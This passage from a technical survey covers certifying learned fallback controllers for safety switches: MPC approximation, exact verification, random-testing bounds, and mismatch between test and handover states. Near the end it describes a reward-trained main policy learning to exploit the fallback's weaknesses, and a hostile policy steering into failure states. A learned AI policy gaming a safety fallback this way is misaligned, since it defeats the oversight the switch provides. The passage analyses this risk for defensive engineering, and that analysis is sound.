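The number of training points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, *n*. Alsmeier and colleagues put it on the order of (*R*/δ)ⁿ, where *R* is the width of the region and δ is the radius. The table uses a range of 0.4 for every variable, as in the reactor, and keeps δ at 0.0060. On a regular grid, the states farthest from the grid points are at the cell centres, half a diagonal away, so the spacing can be at most 2δ/√*n*. The last column gives the time one processor would need to compute the controller's actions at 20.73 milliseconds each.

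| State variables | Grid points | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,200 | 46 seconds |
| 3 | 191,000 | 66 minutes |
| 4 | 19.6 million | 4.7 days |
| 5 | 2.3 billion | 1.5 years |
| 6 | 290 billion | 190 years |
| 8 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 4 million years |

The reactor needed only a third of the 19.6 million points because the planning problem has no solution in the rest of the box. Many processors can share the work, but each additional state variable multiplies it by about a hundred. A drone that flies freely in three dimensions has twelve state variables (position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate), which is far too many for this method.

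Steep controllers need many sample points even in low dimensions. The drone that moves only vertically has two state variables, but its Lipschitz constants of 20 and 25 give a radius of 0.022, while its altitude ranges over 60 metres, so it needed 1,231,052 points. Alsmeier and colleagues suggest dividing the region into parts with their own Lipschitz constants, or sampling mainly where the system goes, but leave both to future work.

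### Kernel interpolation

Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, replace the neural network with a kernel interpolator, a smooth function that passes exactly through every sampled action. Its error at a state *x* is at most

*P*(*x*) · √(‖*f*‖² − ‖*h*‖²).

*P*(*x*) depends only on where the samples are. It is zero at the sampled states and grows with the distance from them. The norms ‖*f*‖ and ‖*h*‖ measure how complicated the original controller and the interpolator are. Everything in the formula can be computed except ‖*f*‖.

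Their program starts with a coarse grid and subdivides it wherever the error bound is still too large, so it concentrates its samples where the controller is hard to copy. For the two-state coolant reactor of Hertneck and colleagues, the program took nine hours to produce a controller that responds in under 50 microseconds. A controller for a cold plasma device took 66 hours. In the worst case, the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

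The controller's unknown norm causes the same difficulty as the unknown Lipschitz constant. The interpolator's norm cannot exceed the controller's, so finite data give only a lower bound, while the proof requires an upper bound. Tokmak and colleagues compute the interpolator's norm at two sampling densities, fit an exponential curve and use its limit as the upper bound. They call this a heuristic that "may fail on some occasions". They also assume without proof that *P* is largest at the centre of each grid cell.

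Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, say that using heuristic values for the norm invalidates all the safety guarantees. They instead estimate the norm using a theorem about how quickly the interpolator's norm approaches the true norm as the samples get denser. The theorem is exact in the limit, but any real calculation uses a finite number of samples, so they describe the method as still partly heuristic.

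They tested it on functions whose norms are known. One of their two estimators is meant to give an upper bound, and it does so in 15 of the 16 cases in their table, though they report that it always does. The exception is a sine wave with an estimate of 4.49873 and a true norm of 4.49880. The shortfall is negligible in practice, but it shows that the estimate isn't a proven bound. On the coolant reactor, Wenzel and colleagues found no violation of the resulting error bound at any point of a 100-by-100 grid. This is encouraging, but the check again leaves out the states between grid points. The method needs dense grids, which limits it to systems with few state variables.

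### Computing the largest gap exactly

If the controller uses a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear constraints, and the network consists of ReLU neurons, the largest error can be calculated without estimating smoothness. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each neuron is either on or off. Once it is fixed which neurons are on, the network is a linear function. The conditions for an optimal MPC plan have a similar form, since each constraint either limits the plan or doesn't.

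In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) describe the learned controller and the controller it approximates in one optimisation problem with on/off variables. They solve it to find the state where the two controllers' actions differ most. The difference at that state is the true worst case over all states, and the designer can compare it with the tolerated error. They demonstrated the method on a power converter.

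Bounding the error at every state is hard because even sixty neurons have 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, on/off patterns, and the solver has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) tried this on a linear system with four state variables and two actions. They trained 100 networks with six layers of ten neurons and 100 with a single layer of sixty, and gave the solver an hour for each. With the tightest preliminary bounds on the neurons, it finished for 73 of the deep networks and 25 of the wide ones. Tightening the bounds helped only a little, apparently because most of the difficulty comes from the description of the MPC controller.

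Drummond and colleagues bounded the same gap in 2022 with semidefinite programming, which takes less computation. This method replaces the on/off choices with an easier continuous problem, so its upper limit is valid but may be well above the true gap.

Neither calculation depends on sampled slopes, but both rely on the linear model. Real machines are nonlinear, so the designer still has to show that the difference between the machine and the model fits within the margin for disturbances. The exact method also doesn't apply to the four-substance reactor, whose controller uses a nonlinear model.

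### Proofs about the network alone

Some proofs analyze the system's behavior under the network directly, without using the original controller. If the system starts from any state in a set and always returns to that set after a few steps, without violating a constraint on the way, then line 3 of the Simplex induction can be proved without bounding the approximation error.

Sosnin and Tsay also computed bounds on the system's state after four steps, which is like analysing a network four times as deep. Simple verifiers track a separate range for each neuron and ignore how neurons depend on each other. Their ranges grow exponentially with depth, even though the real system is settling down. The Lipschitz formula for constraint tightening exaggerates the spread of errors in a similar way. More careful verifiers such as CROWN, which track linear relationships between neurons, reduce this growth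 but don't stop it, and only exact bounds shrank along with the real states.

With the simplest bounds, the solver finished for 76 of the 100 deep networks. With exact bounds, it finished for all 100, but computing those bounds took an average of 19 minutes per network. Each result limits the reachable states in only one direction, so a complete proof has to repeat the last step several times. These proofs also assume that the linear model is correct.

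A Lyapunov function offers another way to avoid the comparison. Like the plan cost in the convergence proof, it is a number that falls at every step until the system reaches its target. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) trains both a controller and a Lyapunov function for a system with unknown equations. The proof accounts for errors in the learned model by using the Lipschitz constants of the model and the real system. A supporting theorem shows that some network can match the real system's values and Lipschitz constant as closely as desired. But the theorem doesn't give the real system's constant, and no finite set of measurements can establish an upper limit on it, so the guarantee rests on an unproved assumption about the physical system rather than the controller.

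For nonlinear MPC, Wang and colleagues come close to a deterministic certificate. Their example has two connected water tanks, one pump and a network with a single hidden layer of 200 neurons. To bound the extra cost of the network's plans, they replace the nonlinear dynamics with simpler convex limits and divide the region into ever smaller pieces. After 200 rounds, the constant part of this bound was zero over much of the region and positive mainly near the target. But the calculation also requires an upper limit on the cost of the network's plans, which they fit to 165 random states in each piece. That limit may fail for up to 5% of the states in a piece, so they caution that it doesn't by itself establish that the system stays in the safe region.

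## What does testing on random samples certify?

Guaranteeing that a learned fallback is safe in every state takes too much computation beyond four or five state variables. Random testing takes much less, but it only puts an upper limit on the share of cases in which the fallback fails. If the fallback passes 459 random tests in a row, an engineer can state with 99% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of cases. The number of tests doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so 459 are enough for a reactor with two or a drone with twelve. The engineer also doesn't need a Lipschitz constant or an analysis of the network.

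Up to 1% of cases may still fail, and the test doesn't show which ones. In a system without random disturbances, the same starting states will lead to failure every time.

### From test runs to a bound

The procedure has four steps:

1. Finish training the network and change nothing afterwards.
2. Draw *n* new starting states independently from a fixed distribution, the *certification distribution*.
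3. Run the fallback from each state and record a pass or a failure.
4. Use the share of passes to compute a lower limit on the true pass rate.

Each test is a whole run, because the proof holds only if the action is accurate at every step. If the network's error exceeds the tolerance in 0.1% of states and a run visits 100 states, up to 10% of runs may contain such an error. The statistics also require independent samples, so each test is a run from an independently drawn starting state rather than a single state from a run, where successive states depend on each other.

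Hertneck and colleagues count a run as a pass only if the network's action stays within the tolerated error η of the original controller's action at every step until the system enters the terminal set. The proven terminal controller can take over from there, so a short simulation also covers all later time.

Suppose that a share *p̂* of the *n* runs passed, and the true pass rate is *p*. Hertneck and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, by which, with confidence 1−δ,

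*p* ≥ *p̂* − √( ln(2/δ) / (2*n*) ).

Halving this margin takes four times as many runs. The margin is also just as wide for a fallback that passes 99.9% of its runs as for one that passes half of them, although a pass rate near 100% varies much less from sample to sample. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Yu and colleagues use, takes advantage of this:

*p* ≥ *p̂* − √( 2*s*² ln(2/δ) / *n* ) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(*n* − 1)).

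Here *s*² is the variance of the results, roughly *p̂*(1 − *p̂*). If every run passes, *s*² is zero and only the last term remains, which shrinks as 1/*n* rather than 1/√*n*.

If each test simply passes or fails, the binomial distribution gives the exact probabilities and the engineer needs neither inequality. Suppose *k* of the *n* runs failed. If the true violation probability were ε, the chance of seeing *k* failures or fewer would be

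Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) of C(*n*, *i*) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *n*. If this chance is at most δ, the engineer can rule out a violation probability of ε or more with confidence 1−δ. With no failures, only the term (1 − ε)ⁿ remains. For ε = 1%, it first falls below 0.01 at *n* = 459.

The table shows how many runs without a failure each bound requires at 99% confidence.

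| Violation probability | Exact binomial | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 1,238 | 26,492 |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 46,000 | about 124,000 | about 265 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 4.6 billion | about 12.4 billion | about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra runs than lowering the certified violation probability. With the exact bound, going from 99% to 99.9999% confidence triples the number of runs, while certifying a violation probability ten times smaller requires ten times as many.

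The fallback can also fail a few tests and still earn the certificate. For ε = 1% at 99% confidence, the engineer needs 662 runs if one fails, 838 if two fail and 1,001 if three fail. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give a simple formula that is always sufficient:

*n* ≥ ( *k* + ln(1/δ) + √(2*k* ln(1/δ)) ) / ε.

For three failures it gives 1,287 runs, somewhat more than the exact number.

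### Two certified networks

Hertneck and colleagues tested their network for the coolant reactor on 34,980 runs, with starting states drawn uniformly from the region where the planning problem has a solution. About 45 runs failed, for a pass rate of 99.87%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.87 percentage points, so the certified pass rate is at least 99% with 99% confidence.

The whole procedure took roughly 500 hours on a quad-core PC. Much of that time probably went into generating the training data, since solving the planning problem took 0.71 seconds on average and the network learned from 1.6 million solutions. Computing these one after another would take about 315 hours.

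The exact binomial bound would have certified about 99.8% from the same runs. A much smaller test would have been enough for the 99% claim. If the true pass rate is 99.87%, a test of 1,001 runs that allows three failures has a 96% chance of passing.

Yu and colleagues wanted to certify a pass rate of at least 90% with 99.999% confidence. Of 100,000 runs, 90.95% passed. The empirical Bernstein bound certifies 90.47%, Hoeffding's inequality certifies 90.17%, and the exact binomial bound would give about 90.6%. The choice of bound matters little here, but somewhat more with fewer runs. Empirical Bernstein and Hoeffding certify 89.3% and 88.5% with 10,000 runs, and 84.2% and 83.6% with 1,000, all below the 90% target. More runs would not raise the certified rate much above 91%, because the network passes only about 91% of the time.

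### Testing the proof's condition or the outcome

This 9% failure rate is compatible with Yu and colleagues' 500,000 simulated runs without a constraint violation, because staying within η is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

The error test is also strict in ways that have little to do with the constraints. The network outputs a plan of five actions, and a run fails if any of the five is off by more than η at any step, even though the system carries out only the first. Yu and colleagues also set η for convergence. By the conditions in their proof, constraint satisfaction alone would allow an error nearly four times as large.

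The 500,000 runs tested the outcome directly, and none failed. By the binomial formula, the violation probability is therefore at most 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence, or about one starting state in 109,000. At the 99.999% confidence that Yu and colleagues used, the limit is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 43,000. The limit from the error test is 9.5%, about 4,000 times higher.

Testing outcomes also takes less computation, because it doesn't require solving the original planning problem at each state for comparison. But it loses the connection to the proof. If a run passes the error test, a plan with all its safety margins exists at every step, so the original controller could take over at any point. A run that merely stays within the limits may pass through states with no such plan, and may come very close to a violation. In one of the 500,000 runs, the state came within 0.000015 of a limit, but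 a count of violations doesn't distinguish this run from others that stayed within the limits.

An outcome test also covers only the time it simulates, so a one-minute test certifies nothing beyond the first minute. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem because their runs end near the target, where the proven linear controller takes over.

### Letting the sample set the limit

So far the engineer has fixed a limit on the error and counted how many runs stay within it. With *scenario optimisation*, the engineer can instead derive the limit from the runs. In general, the method finds the best design that satisfies the constraints in every sampled case and bounds the probability that a new case violates them. In the simplest example, the engineer runs the fallback from 459 random states, records the largest error in each run and uses the largest of these as the limit. With 99% confidence, at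 most 1% of new runs will exceed it.

The same mathematics gives the same number as before. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) gives the general result for convex problems. If the engineer adjusts *d* numbers to fit *n* samples and discards *r* samples by a prescribed procedure, the chance that the violation probability exceeds ε is at most the binomial sum above with *k* = *r* + *d* − 1. With one adjusted number and no discarded samples, *k* is zero. Each additional adjusted number or discarded sample has the same effect on the bound as one more failed test.

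*Conformal prediction* provides a similar limit from fewer runs, but with a weaker guarantee. Suppose the engineer sets the limit at the highest error from 99 runs. If a new run comes from the same distribution, each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the highest error, so the new run has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit. More generally, after *n* runs the engineer sets the limit at the *j*-th smallest error, where *j* is (1 − ε)(*n* + 1) rounded up, and a new run exceeds it with probability at most ε.

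This probability is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. The actual sample may have been unusually mild, which would make the limit too low. With 99 runs, the chance that more than 1% of new runs exceed the limit is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. With 459 runs it is 1%.

O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that conformal prediction and scenario optimization can each reproduce standard results of the other. They also cover calibration-conditional conformal prediction, a stricter form that controls the risk of a misleading sample with the same binomial formula. This form is preferable for a safety certificate because engineers install one particular fallback with one particular limit. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the connection between the theories to design methods that discard samples, and interprets these as permitted exceptions.

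The choice of bound can greatly change the number of samples needed. In *SAVER*, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) wanted to certify that a network's output stays inside a circle 99.9% of the time, with 99.9% confidence. Their software needed 12,510 samples with a scenario formula and 3,800,452 with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which estimates the whole distribution of outputs. The exact binomial formula requires only 6,905. The largest sample allowed a much smaller circle, with a radius of 767 instead of 16,221. But with their settings, the estimate could be off by 0.1 percentage points, so the smaller circle is certified for only 99.8% of outputs.

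### A kite without a tolerated error

For some systems, nobody can calculate a tolerated error. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (Karg, Alamo and Lucia, 2021) studies a kite that tows a boat. The kite must stay at least 100 metres up, but it pulls hardest when it flies close to that limit. A neural network imitates an MPC controller that plans for four combinations of wind speed and aerodynamic performance. The real conditions can differ from all four, the controller has to estimate the kite's position from noisy measurements, and the network adds its own error. According to Karg and colleagues, finding upper limits on these errors is impossible for nonlinear systems in general.

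They therefore add a safety margin and test the outcome. They train four networks on controllers that aim to stay 0, 2, 4 or 6 metres above the real limit. Each simulated run lasts 60 seconds, and its score is the lowest height the kite reaches. For each network, they check whether the fourth-worst score is above 100 metres. If so, at most 2% of runs violate the limit, with a one-in-a-million risk of a misleading sample. This test requires 1,388 runs.

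| Added margin | Runs below 100 m | Lowest height in fourth-worst run | Average pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 728 | 98.3 m | 227.5 kN |
| 2 m | 8 | 99.7 m | 226.0 kN |
| 4 m | 3 | 100.3 m | 224.2 kN |
| 6 m | 1 | 101.8 m | 222.2 kN |

The networks with margins of 4 and 6 metres pass, and Karg and colleagues prefer the first because it pulls harder. It pulls about 1.5% less than the network without a margin. An engineer can also learn more from the heights than from a count of failures. The network with a 2-metre margin misses by only 27 centimetres, so a slightly larger margin would probably be enough.

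The same method works for any score a simulation can produce. Karg and colleagues also certify that the average pull falls below 111 kilonewtons in at most 2% of runs. But they have no proven controller for the end of a run, so their height certificate covers one minute of flight.

### Why testing until it passes is a problem

Karg and colleagues chose the best of four networks after seeing the results, which gave an unsafe network four chances to pass by luck. They corrected for this by allowing each network only a quarter of the total risk δ. The correction adds few runs because the number required depends on the logarithm of δ. One network would have needed 1,297 runs, four need 1,388, and a million would need 2,176. But the engineer has to choose the candidates before the test. A network retrained after someone has looked at the failures depends on the test sample, so it has to be tested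 on a new sample.

Repeating the test on a single network causes the same difficulty. Suppose an engineer wants to certify a violation probability of at most 1% with 99% confidence and stops after 459 runs if none has failed. Otherwise the engineer continues to 662 runs and accepts one failure, then to 838 and accepts two, then to 1,001 and accepts three. Each test would be valid on its own, but a network that fails in just over 1% of cases has about a 2.4% chance of passing at one of the four stages, so the real confidence is only about 97.6%. More stages would reduce it further. If the engineer keeps testing indefinitely, a network exactly at the 1% limit will eventually pass, because random fluctuations will at some point make its observed failure rate low enough.

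The procedure of Hertneck and colleagues has this flaw because, if the bound misses the target, they increase the number of runs and test again until it passes or they reach a maximum number of runs. Strictly speaking, the stated confidence of 99% therefore doesn't apply. Their reported result exceeds 99% by only a few thousandths of a percentage point, as expected from a test that stops as soon as it succeeds.

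The failure to correct for repeated testing is harmless in this case. A network at the 1% limit would have failed about 350 of the 34,980 runs, while the tested network failed about 45. The chance that a network at the limit would fail so few is below 10⁻⁹⁰, so even a million repetitions of the test would not matter. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality is loose enough here to absorb the error. An engineer who uses the exact binomial bound has no such margin and has to correct for repeated testing.

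The simplest remedy is to finish all exploratory testing, then run one final test of fixed size on new samples. Yu and colleagues do this by increasing the sample until the network passes, then repeating the check on an independent sample. If that check fails, they may retrain the network and start again, so there can be several final tests. Their strict confidence level compensates for this. Each final test has at most a 1-in-100,000 chance of approving an unfit network, so the total risk over 100 rounds would be below 1 in 1,000.

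Another remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the attempts in advance. For example, the *k*-th attempt can receive a share of 6/(π²*k*²), because these shares never add up to more than one, however many attempts there are. With a total risk of 1% and ε = 1%, the first attempt then needs 508 runs without a failure, the second 646 and the tenth 966. Alamo and colleagues develop a family of such methods, in which the engineer revises the design after each failed attempt and tests it on a somewhat larger sample. These methods also allow some failures in each test, because a rule that permits none may reject every design, including good ones.

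*A Statistical Learning Theory Approach for Uncertain Linear and Bilinear Matrix Inequalities* (2013) applies the same idea with separate samples for design and testing. The disadvantage, as *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) points out, is that the number of samples needed is not known in advance.

With a *confidence sequence*, the engineer can check the result after every run and stop at any time. The engineer can construct one by betting against the claim that the network fails in at least 1% of cases. The stake starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by 10. If the claim is true, the bet is at best fair, and by Ville's inequality the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The engineer can therefore stop testing and reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches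 100.

This takes 509 runs if none fail, plus about 255 for each failure. With three failures it takes 1,276 runs, compared with 1,001 in a test of fixed size. Placing the same kind of bet against every possible violation probability gives an upper limit on the true probability after each run, and all of these limits are correct at once with 99% confidence. The extra runs seem well worth it for a fallback that engineers keep testing over months.

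### Why one in a billion is out of reach

The last row of the first table is the subject of an old argument about software. In the early 1990s, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considered a flight computer that must have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. If the computer just meets that requirement, testers running one copy would wait an average of 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

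They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell steadily with each fix, and the trend would have reached the target after 23 fixes. But the last of these bugs would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Suppose that a tester has no prior opinion about a program and that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours is then

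*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The chance that the program will last as long again is therefore 50%. The tester needs a billion hours without a failure to expect even odds that the program will survive another billion. A shorter test is enough only if the tester already had strong reasons to trust the program, and then most of the confidence comes from those reasons. For a classical fallback, they could be a proof or decades of service, but a newly trained network has neither.

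A flight computer has to be right many times a second, but a fallback has the advantage of acting only when the switch calls it. The relevant number is therefore its probability of failure per call. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this measure for safety systems such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet their requirement, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. They doubt that such cases are common, because slower systems usually have more to compute for each input. A learned fallback may also have to act for hundreds of steps after each call.

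Computers have since become much faster. The running times that Yu and colleagues report imply that their network takes about 1.7 milliseconds of computing per full run. At that rate, one desktop PC could complete 4.6 billion runs in about three months, so the sample size is no longer an obstacle for a small simulated system.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to their argument and accepted that simulation makes very large tests feasible. In their view, the doubt is then about the testing equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct. If there is a 1% chance that this program overlooks some kind of violation, confidence in the certificate can't exceed 99%, even after a trillion runs. A simulator that misrepresents one case in a million can't support a claim about one case in a billion.

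They also object when readers credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 calls. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Requirements have become stricter. The protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B was allowed to fail in at most one of 10⁷ calls. Establishing this at 99% confidence would take 46 million tests without a failure. For a proposed newer reactor, the requirement was one in 10⁹.

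## Does the certificate hold in the states where the fallback is called?

The right measure for a fallback is its failure probability per call, but only test cases that resemble real calls can establish it. The certificates described so far use other cases. Hertneck and colleagues drew their starting states uniformly, and Karg and colleagues assume a known distribution of starting states, estimation errors and disturbances. Each certificate applies only to the distribution its test cases were drawn from.

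Safety in operation depends on how the fallback performs on the *handover distribution*, the distribution of states in which the switch calls it. These states tend to lie near the edge of the safe set, where the fallback has the least room for error.

The car from the first section shows how much this can matter. It drives at 20 metres per second, and the switch relies on a stopping distance of 40 metres, but the learned fallback brakes too weakly and needs 41.7 metres. An engineer tests the fallback from starting distances chosen uniformly between 40 and 240 metres. The car hits the wall only from distances below 41.7 metres, which make up 0.83% of the range, so a large enough test will certify a violation probability below 1%.

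On the road, the car covers 2 metres between checks. The switch lets it continue if it will still be at least 40 metres from the wall at the next check, so the fallback always takes over between 40 and 42 metres from the wall. If all distances in that range are equally likely, the car crashes in 83% of calls, even though the certificate is correct.

### When calls are rare

Let *q* be the probability, under the certification distribution, that a test case is one in which the switch would call the fallback. Cases that are both calls and failures cannot outnumber all failures, so their probability is at most ε. Dividing by the probability of a call gives

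P(failure given a call) = P(failure and call) / *q* ≤ ε / *q*.

The table shows this bound for a fallback with a certified violation probability of 1%. The last column gives the number of failure-free general test runs that would certify a failure probability of 1% per call at 99% confidence.

| Share of cases that are calls (*q*) | Bound on failures per call if ε = 1% | Runs needed for 1% per call |
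|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 919 |
| 10% | 10% | 4,603 |
| 1% | 100% | about 46,000 |
| 0.5% | none | about 92,100 |

In the last row, ε/*q* is 200%, so the certificate doesn't limit how often the fallback fails when the switch calls it. The fallback could fail on every call and still use only half of the failures the certificate permits. The car comes close to failing on every call. Calls make up 1% of its test range, and failures make up 0.83%, all of them among the calls.

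About 460 of the 92,100 runs in the last row would start from states in which the switch calls the fallback. An engineer who tested only from those states would need almost the same number of runs, 459. The other 91,640 runs would test the fallback from states in which the switch doesn't call it.

The same short proof appears in statistics. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, discuss a doctor who gives each patient a range for the likely effect of a drug. Ranges that are right for 95% of patients overall may still be wrong for every patient under 25. One way to ensure 95% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients is to demand 99.5% overall, which makes the ranges very wide. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it has to work for every possible group of that size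 and assumes nothing about the data. For a fallback, a "group" is any region of states that a main policy might favour. An engineer who wants an error limit that holds in all such regions must therefore accept a very loose one.

Useful limits are easier to get if the engineer can name the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues then compute a separate limit for each group from the test cases in it, and use the largest limit where groups overlap. These limits are useful as long as the sample is large compared with the complexity of the collection of groups. A fallback needs only one group, the cases in which the switch would call it. A fixed switch defines that group before testing starts, although the main policy still determines where in the group the calls occur.

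Without any of this, we can still make the weaker claim that calls ending in failure make up at most a share ε of all cases, provided that the system meets states with the same frequencies as in the test. If ε is larger than *q*, this claim adds nothing, because all calls together already make up a smaller share than ε. Each case must also be a whole trip, because if cases were single states, an ε of 1% would allow an average of six failing states in a one-minute trip with ten checks a second.

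### When the main policy chooses the states

The bound ε/*q* assumes that, among calls, each state is as common in operation as in the test. A main policy usually visits some of them far more often than others. Suppose that no state is more than Γ times as likely in the handover distribution as in the certification distribution (for continuous states, this compares the two densities). The failing states have a total probability of at most ε in the test. In operation, none of them gains more than a factor of Γ, so

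P(failure given a call) ≤ Γ · ε.

The earlier bound is the special case Γ = 1/*q*. For the car, the handover density is 1/2 per metre and the test density is 1/200 per metre, so Γ is 100. Multiplying 0.83% by 100 gives the 83% found above.

With ε = 1%, the bound reaches 100% and is useless once Γ reaches 100. When there are many state variables, this can happen even if the calls are only slightly concentrated in each one. If the calls all fall within half the range of each variable, Γ is at least 2 for one variable but at least 4,096 for the twelve variables of a drone. Certifying 1% per call would then require ε to be at most about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The ε that the engineer needs can therefore depend heavily on the number of state variables, even though the number of random tests for a given ε doesn't, as the previous section explained.

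Training can raise Γ without any ill intent. If a main policy earns reward for arriving early, it learns to drive as fast as the switch permits and brake as late as possible, so its calls to the fallback cluster at the edge of the safe set. It may also learn to exploit the fallback's mistakes. If the fallback brakes too weakly on wet roads and the car therefore loses less time there, training will favour wet roads, where the fallback is also most likely to fail.

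A hostile main policy needs to find only one reachable state where the fallback fails. If it goes there every time, the handover distribution shrinks to that state and the fallback fails in 100% of calls, however small ε is. The classical induction holds even with a hostile main policy because it covers every state in the safe set. A sampled certificate lacks that coverage, and more samples do not restore it. Against an adversary, the engineer needs an error bound at every state or some other protection.

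Γ is also hard to establish when the main policy isn't hostile, because the recorded handovers may miss a narrow region that the policy visits very often. An upper limit on Γ therefore needs an argument about the system, for example that random gusts of wind spread the drone's position over at least a certain distance.

### When the fallback moves into unfamiliar states

Even if the states at handover match those in the test, the fallback may then act for hundreds of steps, and its own actions determine which states it reaches. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that this breaks the usual machine learning assumption that training and test cases come from the same distribution. When a policy trained to copy an expert makes a small mistake, it enters a state that the expert never visited. It has no training data there, so it is more likely to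 make another mistake.

Suppose that the copy chooses a different action from the expert's with probability *e* at each step, measured on states that the expert visits. It makes its first mistake at any given step with probability at most *e*. In the worst case, everything goes wrong from then on, so a mistake at the first of *T* steps spoils *T* steps, a mistake at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

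*e* · (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *e* · *T*(*T* + 1)/2.

This is the quadratic growth in Ross and Bagnell's bound. With *e* = 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound allows an average of five bad steps per run, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no consequences. If any departure from the expert counts as a failure, the limit is the linear one from the previous section, *eT*, or 10% of runs.

Measuring accuracy on the expert's recordings does not detect this drift. Hertneck, Karg and their colleagues tested whole runs, which include the drift, but only from the starting states they sampled.

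The standard remedy in training is to ask the expert what to do in the states that the copy's own mistakes lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method for this called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. DAgger runs the current copy, records the states it reaches, asks the expert what to do in each one, adds the answers to the training data and trains again, repeating this for several rounds. It outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game with a human expert and in Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planner as the expert.

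DAgger suits fallbacks that imitate MPC, because the MPC planner is slow but can label many new states overnight. When the expert is a person, labeling takes a lot of their time. An engineer can also start DAgger's runs from recorded handover states, which adds those states to the training data. The certificate must still be computed from a new sample after training.

#### Exponential growth with continuous actions

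The quadratic bound depends on *e*, the probability of choosing a different action from the expert. *e* can be small for a program that picks one of ten moves, but it is practically always 100% for a controller that sets a braking force, because the network's output almost never equals the expert's to the last decimal place. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which the average error falls in proportion to the number of samples, but the probability of an exact match stays at zero, so the quadratic bound provides no useful guarantee.

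They also show that the real growth can be much worse than quadratic, even for systems that look harmless. In their examples, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, whether the expert acts or nobody does. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner sees recordings of the expert but doesn't know the system's equations and can't try anything out. If the learner produces a smooth policy whose random noise, if any, is the same in every state, its error over *H* steps in the worst case is at least proportional to

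1.05ᴴ × (the error achievable on the expert's own states),

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result doesn't depend on how the learner uses the recordings, so it covers plain imitation as well as reinforcement learning from recorded data.

The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The recordings contain too little information to determine which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but wouldn't imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert closely makes at least one system unstable, and small errors grow there.

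In a simulation of a system that settles down by itself, policies trained by ordinary imitation drifted badly. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing random noise, did better, especially when they committed to four or eight actions at a time. Sending no commands caused larger errors at first, but those errors didn't accumulate, and this approach eventually outperformed every learned policy. For this kind of system, switching the controller off can be a better fallback than using a learned copy of an expert.

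Simchowitz and colleagues constructed these systems to be difficult, so their result describes the worst case rather than the typical one. If the system's equations are known, the learner can in principle avoid the exponential growth by considering only policies that keep the system stable, though the search may take too much computation. Plain imitation also works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states. If they don't and the system itself is unstable, exponential growth can be unavoidable for every kind of policy.

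A fallback that imitates MPC usually falls under the first exception, because the engineer can use the planner's model to run the learned fallback in simulation. The danger is greater when a fallback is trained on recordings of human operators and no simulator is available. Low error on held-out recordings is then weak evidence of safety.

### Testing on real handovers

The direct remedy is to test the fallback in the states where the switch calls it. The engineer runs the main policy with its switch, in simulation or under supervision, and saves the state at each call, then restarts the simulator from each saved state with the fallback in control. If 459 independent handovers all end safely, the earlier binomial formula gives a failure probability per call of at most 1% with 99% confidence, and this bound doesn't depend on *q* or Γ.

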